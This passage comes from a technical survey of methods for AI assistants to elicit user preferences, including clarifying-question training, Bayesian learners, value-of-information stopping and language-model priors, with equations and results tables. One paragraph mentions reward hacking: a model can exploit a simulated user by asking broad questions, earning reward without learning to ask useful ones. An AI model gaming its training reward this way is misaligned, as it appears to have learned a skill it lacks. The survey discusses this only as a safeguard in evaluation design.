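| Agent | Satisfaction, seen personas | Satisfaction, unseen personas | Questions, unseen personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
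| Untrained | 34.7% | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Untrained, reasons before acting | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Adapted version of STaR-GATE | 34.1% | 33.5% | 2.0 |
| Reflection-DPO | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher, knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

Reflection-DPO did almost as well with new personas as with those it was trained on, so it had not just memorised them. This is a fairly easy form of generalisation, though, because the tasks were the same and many preferences recur across personas.

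Without the reflection step, satisfaction on unseen personas fell to 16.5%, well below that of the agent that never asked questions. The student had copied choices that made sense only to someone who knew the user. STaR-GATE's questioner had a similar problem when it was trained on the oracle's responses.

Whether the trained agent asked better questions is less clear. On unseen personas, it did 8.6 percentage points better than the untrained agent but asked about seven more questions, and an untrained agent that asked before every action did better still. That agent wasted some questions on facts it could have checked in the kitchen, such as whether the stove was on medium heat. A comparison with an untrained agent limited to about ten questions would have been useful, but Patel and colleagues did not include one.

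The Reflection-DPO paper acknowledges that the model asks more questions than it needs to, because the training never penalises a question. It asked four or five more questions than there were relevant preferences. A user might tolerate ten questions about breakfast once if the agent remembered the answers the next morning, but this one starts afresh each time.

### Learning to ask within a limit

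*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) addressed both weaknesses by limiting the number of questions and measuring how much of the improvement came from asking. The assistant writes descriptions for an image generator. For each training example, a language model splits a detailed, human-written caption of a photograph into separate facts, hides between 1 and 15 of them, and rewrites the rest as an ordinary request. One request describes a yellow caution sign on a pole but leaves out the black horse and buggy on the sign.

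The assistant, Qwen3-8B, questions a simulated user who has the full caption, then writes its own description of the picture. Its reward is the share of the k hidden details that this description contains:

$$u_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i$$

where cᵢ is 1 if detail i is present and 0 if it is missing. An assistant that recovers six of eight details scores 0.75. For each request, the assistant holds 32 conversations, and reinforcement learning strengthens what it did in those that scored above the group's average. A detail that is easy to guess from the request tends to raise all 32 scores, so it has little effect on what the assistant learns.

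With one question per hidden detail, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the details in the test requests and the trained one recovered 78.2%. Without questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, respectively. Nearly all of the gain therefore depended on the conversation, since training had not made the assistant better at guessing.

Training did not teach the assistant when to stop asking. When it could choose how many questions to ask, up to two per hidden detail, it asked too few and recovered less of the profile, probably because it had trained with a fixed number of questions and never had to decide when to stop. Training with simulated users who lost patience did not help it cope with such users later.

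Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the assistant with 76 people, who tried to recreate photographs and could stop answering at any time. Participants answered an average of 2.8 questions from the trained assistant and 4.9 from the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds with the trained assistant and 534 with the untrained one. The trained assistant's questions also improved the match between the final image and the photograph about twice as much as the untrained assistant's did, although both improvements were small. This evidence is better than that for the other methods, which were tested only with simulated users.

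Effort fell less than the number of questions did, because the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer. For example, the untrained assistant might ask what colour the lanterns were, while the trained one asked what details to include in the background.

A model can exploit a simulated user by asking broad questions. Deng and colleagues warn that if the simulated user reveals its goal even in reply to a generic question, the model can earn the reward without learning to ask useful ones. Their simulated user therefore reveals information only in response to specific, relevant questions. Pranav M R and colleagues instructed their simulated user to give one detail at a time, but 31% of its answers to the trained assistant contained at least two hidden details. These answers probably inflated the 78.2% result, though the broad questions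 also worked with people.

They worked partly because each participant had the target photograph on the screen. A shopper has no such picture. A beginner buying boots would not think to mention width if asked what details matter, and would need to be asked about width specifically.

### What the questioner learns

GPT-4 invented the hidden users in *STaR-GATE* from a prompt for people who could be characters in a story with a complex plot. One is a semi-retired criminal profiler who writes crime novels and is learning Creole cooking. The oracle's response to another, an astrophysicist preparing for a job interview, mentions her sailing and the mysterious letters she has been receiving. A questioner that learns from such responses may get credit for asking about hobbies that have little to do with the interview.

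The way a simulated user talks can be just as artificial. In *PB-GRPO* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 plays people who reveal their preferences only indirectly, through tone, reactions and choice of topic. A model trained on these conversations learns how Claude hints at a preference, which may not be how people do it.

Training of this kind seems mainly to help a model use knowledge it already has. When Andukuri and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as questioner, role-player and oracle, it won 65% of comparisons after one round, compared with 66% when GPT-4 was the oracle. GPT-4's knowledge of what would suit each person therefore added almost nothing, though GPT-4 had still written the personas. The image assistant's results also suggest this, since training on hundreds of captions made it much better at finding out what a photograph contained by asking questions, but no better at guessing without them.

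Some of the hidden material comes from people rather than language models. People wrote the photo captions and the breakfast preferences, and the film profiles summarise real ratings. A questioner could in principle learn from those ratings which tastes are common and which go together. Montazeralghaem and colleagues did not compare their model with one trained on invented viewers, so it is unclear whether their model learned this or only the order of the questions.

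Even perfectly realistic user profiles would leave out what a shop has in stock, so a model trained on the profiles of thousands of real hikers could still ask about waterproofing when the shop's stock makes the answer irrelevant.

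## OPEN: the model names the features, a Bayesian learner picks the question

In GATE, the language model both chose the questions and interpreted the answers. In OPEN (Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language), Handa and colleagues used GPT-4 to name the features and word the questions, and a small statistical learner to choose the questions and keep track of the answers.

For news articles, OPEN goes through six steps:

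1. GPT-4 reads a short description of the domain and lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science.
2. GPT-4 also ranks the features by importance, and the ranking sets the prior. Each feature has a weight, which is positive if the reader likes it and negative if not. The prior for each weight is a bell curve that peaks at zero, and features that GPT-4 ranks higher get a wider curve.
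3. The learner compares imaginary articles that have two of the ten features each. There are 990 possible pairs, and it picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
4. GPT-4 turns this pair into an ordinary question and writes an example article for each side.
5. The reader picks one side, and the learner updates the weights.
6. To predict a choice between two real articles, GPT-4 scores both on the ten features and the learner compares their totals.

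The prior uses only a little of GPT-4's knowledge. A wide curve for science means that readers probably differ a lot in how much they like science, but it doesn't show whether this reader likes it. Arcanjo and colleagues ask a model for much more by having it state priors as willingness to pay.

### One update

The learner uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for choices between two options:

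$$P(a \text{ over } b \mid \theta) = \sigma\big(\theta \cdot \phi(a) - \theta \cdot \phi(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here φ(a) lists the features of option a, and θ·φ(a) adds up the user's weights for those features. If two options have the same total, the user has a 50% chance of picking either one. If one option's total is 2 points higher, the user has an 88% chance of picking it.

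The learner cannot calculate the exact posterior over all possible sets of weights, so it uses a particle filter, which keeps a collection of candidate sets and adjusts how much each one counts. Suppose the only features are science and politics, and there are three equally likely candidates. The learner offers one article about science and one about politics, and the reader picks science.

| Candidate | Weight for science | Weight for politics | Probability of picking science | Prior | Posterior |
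|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

Each posterior is the prior multiplied by the probability of the reader's answer, rescaled so that the column adds up to 1. The predicted chance that the reader will pick science again rises from 50% to 69%. Entropy falls only from 1.58 to 1.27 bits, because even a reader who prefers politics sometimes picks the science article. OPEN then fits a bell curve to the reweighted candidates and draws new candidates from it, so later questions can separate candidates that are closer together.

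### The study with news readers

Handa and colleagues tested six combinations of questioner and predictor, with 39 to 48 people in each. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then read the headlines and opening lines of 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles and chose one article from each pair. The score was the gain in accuracy summed over time, much like the measure in the GATE study.

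Given the same questions and answers, OPEN's learner predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 made poorer use of the evidence, much as it lost track of the answers in the animal game. OPEN's questions also helped. When the learner made the predictions in both cases, it did better with OPEN's questions than with the pairwise questions GPT-4 wrote without any calculation.

When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions did far better than pairwise questions of either kind. The complete OPEN system still did better than GPT-4 with open questions, because OPEN's predictor improved the predictions more than open questions did. Open questions with OPEN's predictor might have done best, but Handa and colleagues could not test that combination because the learner can only process a choice between two options.

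GPT-4's wording mattered too. When participants saw only a list of features for each option and had to interpret it themselves, the predictions became significantly worse. People were also poor at stating their own priorities. Handa and colleagues asked participants to rank the ten features, but the rankings, which can put science above politics without showing by how much, predicted their choices less well than the learned weights did.

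### A feature list fixed in advance

GPT-4 writes the ten features before the reader answers any questions, and the answers cannot change the list. One test article was about the fighting over who governs Myanmar, and a reader with family there would probably choose it over most others. But if the list has only a general feature for politics, the learner cannot represent this interest. It may become more certain about the ten weights and still miss what matters most to this reader.

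An open question gives the reader a chance to mention Myanmar, which is probably one reason open questions did so well. But the model's assumptions can still shape the conversation. Participants complained that GPT-4's open questions were repetitive, and one felt the chatbot ignored their input "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

The list also comes from GPT-4's general knowledge of news, not from the articles on offer, so OPEN can waste a question, as with the waterproof question in the boots example. OPEN gives a precise way to choose among features, but the quality of those features is limited by the model's first guess. Handa and colleagues suggest letting the system add features during the conversation when its uncertainty grows.

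### Training a model to update its beliefs

OPEN avoids GPT-4's weakness by giving the calculation to another program. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026, first posted in 2025) tried to teach the skill to the language model itself.

In Qiu and colleagues' task, the assistant learns a user's preferences but does not choose the questions. In each of five rounds, it sees three flights, recommends one, and then finds out which one the simulated user wanted. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each of these, the user has a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. This gives 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one with no preferences at all. After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, where random guessing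 would be right a third of the time.

With only 624 possibilities, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. This ideal learner starts by treating every possible user as equally likely, then rules out those who would have made a different choice. It was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Eight language models without extra training, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, finished between 37% and 58%, and most hardly improved after the first round. People in the assistant's role went from 39% to 47%.

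Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, improved little with step-by-step reasoning or with 30 rounds instead of five. Telling it the ideal learner's conclusions about the user didn't improve its direct recommendations either, so part of the problem was applying the preferences, as it was for the assistants in the benchmark by Tsaknakis and colleagues.

Bayesian teaching is supervised fine-tuning on conversations between the ideal learner and simulated users, with ten conversations for each of the 624 users. The model learns to give the ideal learner's recommendations, including the wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues compared this with training on recommendations from an oracle that had access to the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. The figures show accuracy after one round and after five.

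| Model | Untrained | Trained on the oracle | Trained on the ideal learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The ideal learner is a better teacher than the oracle, even though it makes mistakes and the oracle is always right. The oracle's first recommendation depends on information that the student doesn't have, as with the breakfast agent trained without the reflection step. The ideal learner recommends only what the evidence so far supports, so its mistakes are informative in a way that random ones are not. When Qiu and colleagues made 40% of the oracle's recommendations wrong at random, the trained model barely beat the untrained one.

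After Bayesian teaching, the models made the same recommendation as the ideal learner about 80% of the time. They also did better on tasks outside their training, including flights with up to eight features, hotels, and real products from an online shop. The shop is the most useful test because it is hard to list every preference a shopper might have and build an ideal learner for it. Bayesian teaching had a smaller advantage over oracle training there, and a model trained directly on shopping conversations did better than both.

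Results were more mixed when Qiu and colleagues had 500 real people choose flights. Every method was less accurate than with simulated users. Untrained models did well from the start, probably because many people want cheap flights, but they did not improve over the rounds, while the trained models did. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes the untrained models' habit of assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. This is a reasonable prior for most travellers, but the model needs to drop it when a traveller keeps choosing expensive flights.

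They also did better than the ideal learner with these users. The ideal learner assumes that people always choose the flight that suits them best, so a single careless choice can permanently rule out the user's true preferences. Participants often made choices that contradicted the preferences they had stated. A learner based on the Bradley-Terry model would work better, because after a surprising choice it lowers the probability of the candidate preferences that conflict with it, but never to zero.

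The study by Qiu and colleagues also gives some support to OPEN's division of labour. They asked untrained models to state the user's preferences, then had an ordinary program use those preferences to pick a flight. The program's picks were more accurate than the models' own picks. Bayesian teaching is more useful where no one can write such a program. Its main limit for elicitation is that the trained model only observes choices, so the experiments do not show whether it would also ask better questions. It is also unclear whether larger models trained to reason at length would gain as much.

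### Weighing a question against its cost

Neither OPEN nor Bayesian teaching decides when to stop. OPEN's participants answered questions until their five minutes ran out. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a system that decides whether to stop at every turn and needs no training. REVOIR also lets the list of possible preferences change during the conversation, while OPEN keeps it fixed.

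In REVOIR, a language model proposes descriptions of what the user might want and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far. The scores become probabilities. After every answer, the model can drop unlikely candidates and propose new ones. For each question it might ask, REVOIR simulates how a user with each candidate set of preferences would reply, updates the probabilities, and estimates how well it could do the task afterwards.

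When an action ends the conversation, the comparison is between

$$V_{\text{act}}(b) = \max_a \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, G(a, \theta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_{\text{ask}}(b) = \sum_y p(y)\, V_{\text{act}}(b_y) - c$$

Here b is the current belief, b_y is the belief after the answer y, G(a, θ) measures how well action a suits a person with preferences θ, and c is the penalty for asking the question. REVOIR asks only if the second value is higher.

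Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that a shopper needs wide boots. A wide boot is worth 90 points to a shopper who needs one and 50 to a shopper who doesn't. A regular boot is worth 30 and 90 points, respectively. If the assistant recommends the wide boot without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78 points. If it first asks whether the shopper needs wide boots, it can always recommend a boot worth 90. The question adds 12 points, so it is worth asking if the burden of answering is less than 12 points. Asking whether the shopper hikes alone or with friends might provide a full bit of information, but it adds nothing if the same boot is best either way.

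Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on the ADAPT breakfast tasks with two kinds of candidates. One version kept six complete profiles of the user. The other kept 16 separate yes-or-no preferences, such as butter over oil, each with its own probability. They also tried adding the profiles of other personas to the prompt as examples. These are the shares of preferences satisfied for personas not among the examples:

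| Candidates | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Six whole profiles | 33.0% | 50.2% |
| Sixteen separate preferences | 49.5% | 56.0% |

Every version asked roughly two questions. When given examples, the version with separate preferences did 13 percentage points better than Reflection-DPO and 5 points better than the agent that asked before every action, both of which asked far more questions. Separate preferences probably work better than six complete guesses because they can combine in 65,536 ways, and six guesses are unlikely to include the right combination.

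REVOIR also uses more than the model's general knowledge. Its prompt for separate preferences describes the kitchen, so the model can propose preferences about food that is there. The examples add information about other users. They improved the results by 6.5 points for separate preferences and 17.2 points for whole profiles. For personas among the examples, the best version reached 58.8%, but this figure is less informative because the user's own profile was in the prompt.

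It is hard to tell how much the two questions contributed. The untrained agent asked roughly as many questions and satisfied only 34.3%, so much of the gain may come from planning breakfast around a list of likely preferences. Testing a version of REVOIR that never asks would have settled this, but the results do not include one. REVOIR may also have stopped asking too early because it looks only one question ahead, like the greedy agent in Boutilier's ring example.

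### When value beats information

A second test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film and television versions. The assistant could ask which version the user meant. A language model scored the assistant's final answer from 0 to 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran a version of REVOIR that chose questions by expected information gain, so the two versions differed only in the criterion for choosing questions.

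With Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR reached its best score, 0.553, with 5.6 questions. The information-gain version asked up to 9 but never scored above 0.540. It kept asking questions to identify the user's exact meaning after they had stopped improving the answer. REVOIR asked even fewer questions when the user could correct a wrong answer, since a correction also provides information. Its most accurate setting then needed 3.6 questions and corrections in total. The information-gain version scored slightly higher, 0.577 against 0.569, but needed 6.9.

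These differences are small, and a simple prompt did nearly as well with Llama. When told to reason before each step, Llama scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions. REVOIR scored 0.540 with 3.1 questions at one setting, but processed more than five times as much text. The case for REVOIR is stronger with GPT-5.4-mini. With ordinary prompting, that model seldom asked questions and answered less accurately than it did with REVOIR. Letting it reason for longer generally made it ask even fewer questions.

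Sometimes the best response to an ambiguous request is to cover several meanings at once. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher when it reasoned and then answered directly than with any method that asked questions. It tended to write long answers, such as listing the actors from four versions of a film. The scoring did not penalise length, so it may have rated these answers higher than a user who wanted one name would.

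### Judging whether an answer matters

REVOIR calculates whether to ask, while most assistants leave this to the model's judgement. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested that judgement on problems where an exact solver could determine the right decision. In one type of problem, a group is choosing an apartment and one comparison in its preferences is missing. If the same apartment is best whichever way the comparison goes, the model should choose it without asking. If the best apartment depends on the comparison, the model should ask. If no apartment meets the group's requirements, questions about preferences can't help, and the model should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements.

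The problems came in pairs that had the same kind of gap but needed different responses, so a model that asked whenever something was missing would get one problem in each pair wrong. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 92.6% of 4,320 problems and got both problems right in 85.6% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on problems where it should have acted without asking. Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar bias, with 468 of its 551 errors on such problems.

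This is the opposite of what Zhang, Bao and colleagues found with real requests, where models rarely asked about missing information. In the apartment problems, however, the gap is visible and the prompt offers asking as a possible response, whereas in an ordinary request the model has to notice the gap itself. Models seem to overlook missing information that nobody points out and to overrate its importance when the gap is obvious.

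Models did better when they had to write out the possibilities. On a subset of 2,160 problems, GPT-6 Astra got 85.7% of pairs right with the original prompt and 89.2% when the prompt specified exactly what the response should contain. When the model also had to give evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference, this rose to 95.2%. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 74.1% to 88.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 84.4% to 94.0%. This evidence is close to what REVOIR computes before choosing whether to ask. But the problems include no probabilities and no penalty for asking. With real users, acting on a likely guess can be better than asking, even when the answer could change the choice.

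After feedback in the same conversation, GPT-6 Astra also reached a correct final action 99.1% of the time on 540 problems that required a question or a change to the requirements. This is much better than the older models did with flights, but these problems were easier to interpret. Li, Lin and colleagues gave the preferences as explicit rankings, while the flight assistants had to infer them from a few choices.

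## Agentic-Priors: how much survey data the model's knowledge replaces

OPEN takes only a ranking of features from the language model to form its prior. In Agentic-Priors, Arcanjo and colleagues ask the model for amounts, such as how many francs a particular commuter would pay to save an hour. They also calculate how many people one would have to survey to get an equally good prior. This measures the value of the model's internal knowledge by the amount of survey data it replaces.

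### From francs to probabilities

The method uses a multinomial logit model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. If x_j lists the attributes of option j, such as its price and travel time, and β lists the user's coefficients for those attributes, the probability of choosing j is

$$P(j) = \frac{\exp(x_j \cdot \beta)}{\sum_l \exp(x_l \cdot \beta)}$$

The coefficients have no natural units. Doubling all of them leaves the user's favourite option unchanged and only makes the choices more predictable, so a language model has little basis for giving their values. But its training data probably includes a good deal about what people pay to avoid delays.

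For a Swiss travel survey, the prompt describes a traveller, for example a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes second class and pays her own fare. It asks what she would pay to save an hour. It also asks how much more she would pay for the train, or for a car, than for Swissmetro (a proposed magnetic-levitation line) if time and cost were the same. A program then converts each stated amount a_k into a coefficient:

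$$\beta_k = \delta_k\, c\, \frac{a_k}{u_k}$$

Here u_k converts the units, and δ_k is −1 for things people pay to reduce, such as travel time, and +1 otherwise. The constant c sets the value of one unit of money and equals 1 in all the tests. The coefficient on price is −c.

Suppose the model outputs a value of time of 30 francs per hour. A minute is then worth half a franc, so the coefficient for time is −1 × 30/60 = −0.5. A trip that is 20 minutes faster and 8 francs more expensive saves time worth 10 francs, so it is better by 2 francs. If the faster trip is by Swissmetro, the slower one is by ordinary train, and the traveller would pay 5 francs extra to take the ordinary train, then the train is better by 3 francs.

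The logit formula alone would turn a lead of 2 into an 88% chance of choosing the faster trip, which is far too certain for 2 francs. Arcanjo and colleagues therefore divide everything by the standard deviation of prices in the survey. If that is 20 francs, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance to 52%. The language model supplies the trade-offs, and a fixed assumption determines how consistently people follow them.

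The prior for each coefficient is a normal distribution centred on the resulting value, with a standard deviation of 1. A Bayesian learner updates these distributions after every choice it observes.

### Tests on seven sets of choices

Arcanjo and colleagues used seven existing datasets and held out 100 people from each for testing. The London data record real trips, and the others are surveys with hypothetical options. The language model was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model. The actual terms are disguised in the public credit-card data, so for that survey the model rated each feature from −100 to 100 instead of giving it a monetary value. Arcanjo and colleagues also tried seven other open models on up to three datasets. These were mostly about as accurate, but Gemma 3 12B did worse on two datasets because its monetary values were implausibly large.

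The closest competing method was *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024), which was developed for medical prediction. It asks a language model for the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient, repeats the request in 100 different wordings, and combines the answers into one prior for the task. On private data about urinary infections in people with dementia, the predictive model reached its peak accuracy 220 days earlier in the study with this prior than with an uninformed one.

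The table shows the percentage of a person's choices that each method predicted correctly before seeing any of that person's choices. The survey model is a hierarchical Bayes model, which learns average preferences and how preferences vary from other people's choices. It learned from between 284 and 1,204 people.

| Dataset | Uninformed prior | AutoElicit | Direct prediction | Agentic-Priors, task only | Agentic-Priors, with profile | Survey model, with profile |
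|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 25.8 | 69.3 | 56.7 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 22.9 | 44.1 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| Cars, US | 33.6 | 48.9 | 47.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 46.0 | 41.6 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric cars | 48.5 | 41.1 | 49.4 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 27.3 | 48.3 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 66.1 | 56.1 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

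With a profile of the person, Agentic-Priors beat the uninformed prior everywhere, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The largest gains somewhat overstate the benefit, because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing on the Swiss and London data, where guessing would have been right 35% and 25% of the time, respectively.

Agentic-Priors was significantly more accurate than AutoElicit on the London, electric-car and beer data, and less accurate on the Swiss data. The other three comparisons were inconclusive. AutoElicit was at a disadvantage because it does not ask the model about baseline preferences, such as preferring driving to walking when time and cost are equal. This may explain part of its poor result in London.

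For direct prediction, the same language model read the profile and any earlier choices in its prompt and gave a probability for each option. It was up to 18 points less accurate than Agentic-Priors at cold start and never significantly better. On four datasets it fell further behind as it saw more choices, by up to 17 points. The untrained models that Qiu and colleagues tested on flight choices also had trouble learning from a user's choices.

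After one observed choice, the model's prior was no longer more accurate than the uninformed prior on the London, electric-car and beer data. It was still 2 to 4 points more accurate on the Swiss, US car and credit-card data.

### The exchange rate

To measure how much survey data the prior replaces, Arcanjo and colleagues fitted the survey model to random groups of between 2 and 400 people. The exchange rate is the group size at which the survey model starts to outperform Agentic-Priors. They calculated it for both accuracy and log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a method gave to the option the person chose. A method that gave that option 50% has a log-loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 10% has a log-loss of 2.30, so log-loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

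| Dataset | People surveyed, by log-loss | People surveyed, by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 10 | 6 |
| London trips | 18 | under 6 |
| Cars, US | 7 | under 2 |
| Cars, China | 6 | 3 |
| Electric cars | 18 | under 3 |
| Beer | 38 | 65 |
| Credit cards | 12 | 4 |

The prior therefore replaces survey data from roughly 6 to 40 people as measured by log-loss, but from only about six or fewer as measured by accuracy on every dataset except beer. The beer figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 19 to 432 people.

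Surveying a handful of people is enough to show roughly what the average person prefers, which the language model has to guess. But a survey model fitted to so few people is often badly overconfident. Log-loss penalises this overconfidence, while accuracy only measures whether the top prediction was right. So part of the log-loss figure reflects the weakness of tiny surveys. On the Chinese car data, the prior was worth survey data from about six people even though its log-loss was slightly worse than that of the uninformed prior.

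Each person also made several choices, so ten Swiss travellers amount to 90 answers, which a busy shop would collect quickly.

Survey data also show how preferences vary across people and correlate with each other. When Arcanjo and colleagues kept the language model's averages but took the variation and correlations from the full survey, accuracy on credit cards after 11 observed choices rose from 70.9% to 77.5%, close to the complete survey model's 77.9%. The same swap made almost no difference at cold start, so the language model's averages limited accuracy at first, and the missing information about other people slowed improvement later.

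### Knowledge of the task and of the person

Most of the prior's value came from the description of the task. On the Swiss data, a prompt with a generic traveller raised accuracy by 30 points, and adding the person's profile raised it by only 7 more. Removing the profile left the exchange rate in log-loss about the same on every dataset except the Swiss and beer data.

This is partly because the profiles contained little useful information. The survey model hardly gained from them either, except on the London and beer data. The London profiles recorded driving licences, cars and free travel passes, which are directly relevant to how someone travels, and adding them raised Agentic-Priors' accuracy by 15 points. The credit-card profiles gave only age, gender and income, and adding them lowered accuracy by 3 points, so the language model apparently drew wrong inferences from them.

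In an earlier experiment on travel time, GPT-4o similarly matched the average traveller well but underestimated how much travellers differ. In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) had GPT-4o rank driving routes as travellers with different incomes and trip purposes. Its rankings implied an average value of $7.92 per hour saved, within the human range of $6.02 to $10.56. But when the traveller's wage rose from $15 to $50 an hour, the value rose only from $6.74 to $8.77, a smaller increase than researchers find in real travellers.

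### Stated ranges that are too narrow

Agentic-Priors uses the same prior spread for every coefficient because the language model's own estimates of its uncertainty gave worse predictions. On the Swiss data, Arcanjo and colleagues also asked the model for a plausible range around each amount. When those ranges set the prior's spread, six observed choices reduced log-loss only from 0.883 to 0.842, compared with a reduction from 0.853 to 0.624 with the fixed spread.

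The ranges had to be about 16 times wider before the learner improved as fast as it did with the fixed spread. For example, a range of 28 to 32 francs per hour would become −2 to 62, which rules out very little. Widening the ranges this much did not solve the problem, because it made the predictions at cold start much worse.

Overconfidence of this kind is common. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models for population statistics with 95% intervals, and the intervals contained the true value only 9–44% of the time. More reasoning did not reliably help. A statistical correction brought that share close to 95%, but it needs a set of questions with known answers, which an assistant lacks at cold start.

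Asking the model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. Arcanjo and colleagues built a prior from the spread of eight answers per person, but it was also too narrow to learn from. Zou and Liu (2026) found the reason in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, a study of statistical predictions such as house prices. A model's errors were almost the same from one answer to the next, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repetitions, rewordings and two companies' models. The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer. This casts doubt on how much AutoElicit gains from its 100 wordings.

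### What a model would pay for a hotel room

Researchers can also convert coefficients inferred from choices into money, because willingness to pay in a logit model is generally a ratio of coefficients (NYU Stern, *Discrete Choice Modeling*). In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) estimated willingness to pay for three language models that chose between hotel rooms on a user's behalf. Each model made 240 choices between two rooms costing 1,600 to 3,200 Hong Kong dollars a night. The table gives the implied value of each feature in Hong Kong dollars, next to estimates from a 2015 study of human guests.

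| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models assigned value to the right things, but the amounts were often several times too high or too low. The amounts also depended on wording. Removing the description of the club's breakfast and evening cocktails from the prompt cut the club's value by about half. Adding sunsets and famous people's boats to the description of the harbour view roughly doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. A hotel could exploit this by writing longer descriptions.

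Information about the user had even larger effects. For a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's choices implied that club access was worth $92,562, about 180 times the estimate for human business guests. For a student on a tight budget, Gemini always picked the cheaper room. The personas partly explain these extreme results, because they included instructions to put comfort or economy first, whereas Yan and colleagues gave GPT-4o only facts such as a wage. A profile can evidently make a model react too little or far too much, depending on how it is written.

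Reusens and colleagues inferred amounts from choices, while Agentic-Priors asks for them directly, so the errors may differ in size. The designer of Agentic-Priors also writes the definitions in the prompt, which gives sellers less room to influence the numbers. Still, the hotel results are a good reason to trust the direction of a stated preference more than its amount. Zou and Liu found the same pattern in three problems based on known formulas, where the model gave every relevant variable the right sign but got the sizes wrong.

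A wrong amount does limited damage if the prior is wide enough for the user's choices to correct it. It does more damage if the assistant acts on the first estimate without asking anything. Agentic-Priors has no method for choosing questions. In the tests, the learner saw each person's choices in random order, and Arcanjo and colleagues leave question selection to future work. A learner like OPEN's could start from this prior and choose questions by expected information gain. A realistic spread would then matter even more. If an assistant trusted a range of 28 to 32 francs, it would expect to learn almost nothing by asking about time and money, so it would not ask and would never discover that this traveller doesn't mind a slow train.

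## PEBOL and LILO: questions chosen against a known set of options

The assistant in the boots example wasted a question on waterproofing because it did not know which boots were available. An agent that has the list of options can work out, before asking a question, how each possible answer would divide them. To do this, it also needs to predict how someone who wants a particular product would answer, which a language model can do from its general knowledge.

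### A simulated buyer for every product

Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, built an early system of this kind with GPT-4. The prompt lists ten products of one type, such as HDMI cables or phone cases, and the customer wants one of them. Each turn has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the list and the conversation so far, and proposes eight yes-or-no questions.
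2. For every question and every product, GPT-4 answers as a buyer of that product would.
3. A program uses these answers to calculate the expected information gain of each question, and puts the best one to the customer.
4. After the reply, the program updates the probability of each product.

Take three phone cases that are equally likely at first, and the question "Does it need to survive a drop?" The customer replies "yes".

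| Case | Prior | Probability that its buyer says yes | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rugged | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Plain silicone | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Thin leather | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

This is the same kind of update as in OPEN. The question's expected information gain was 0.35 bits, while a question that every buyer would answer the same way, such as the one about waterproof boots, would have an expected gain of zero.

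The actual system was cruder than this example. GPT-4 answered only yes or no for each simulated buyer, and the system set a product's probability to zero if its buyer's answer differed from the customer's.

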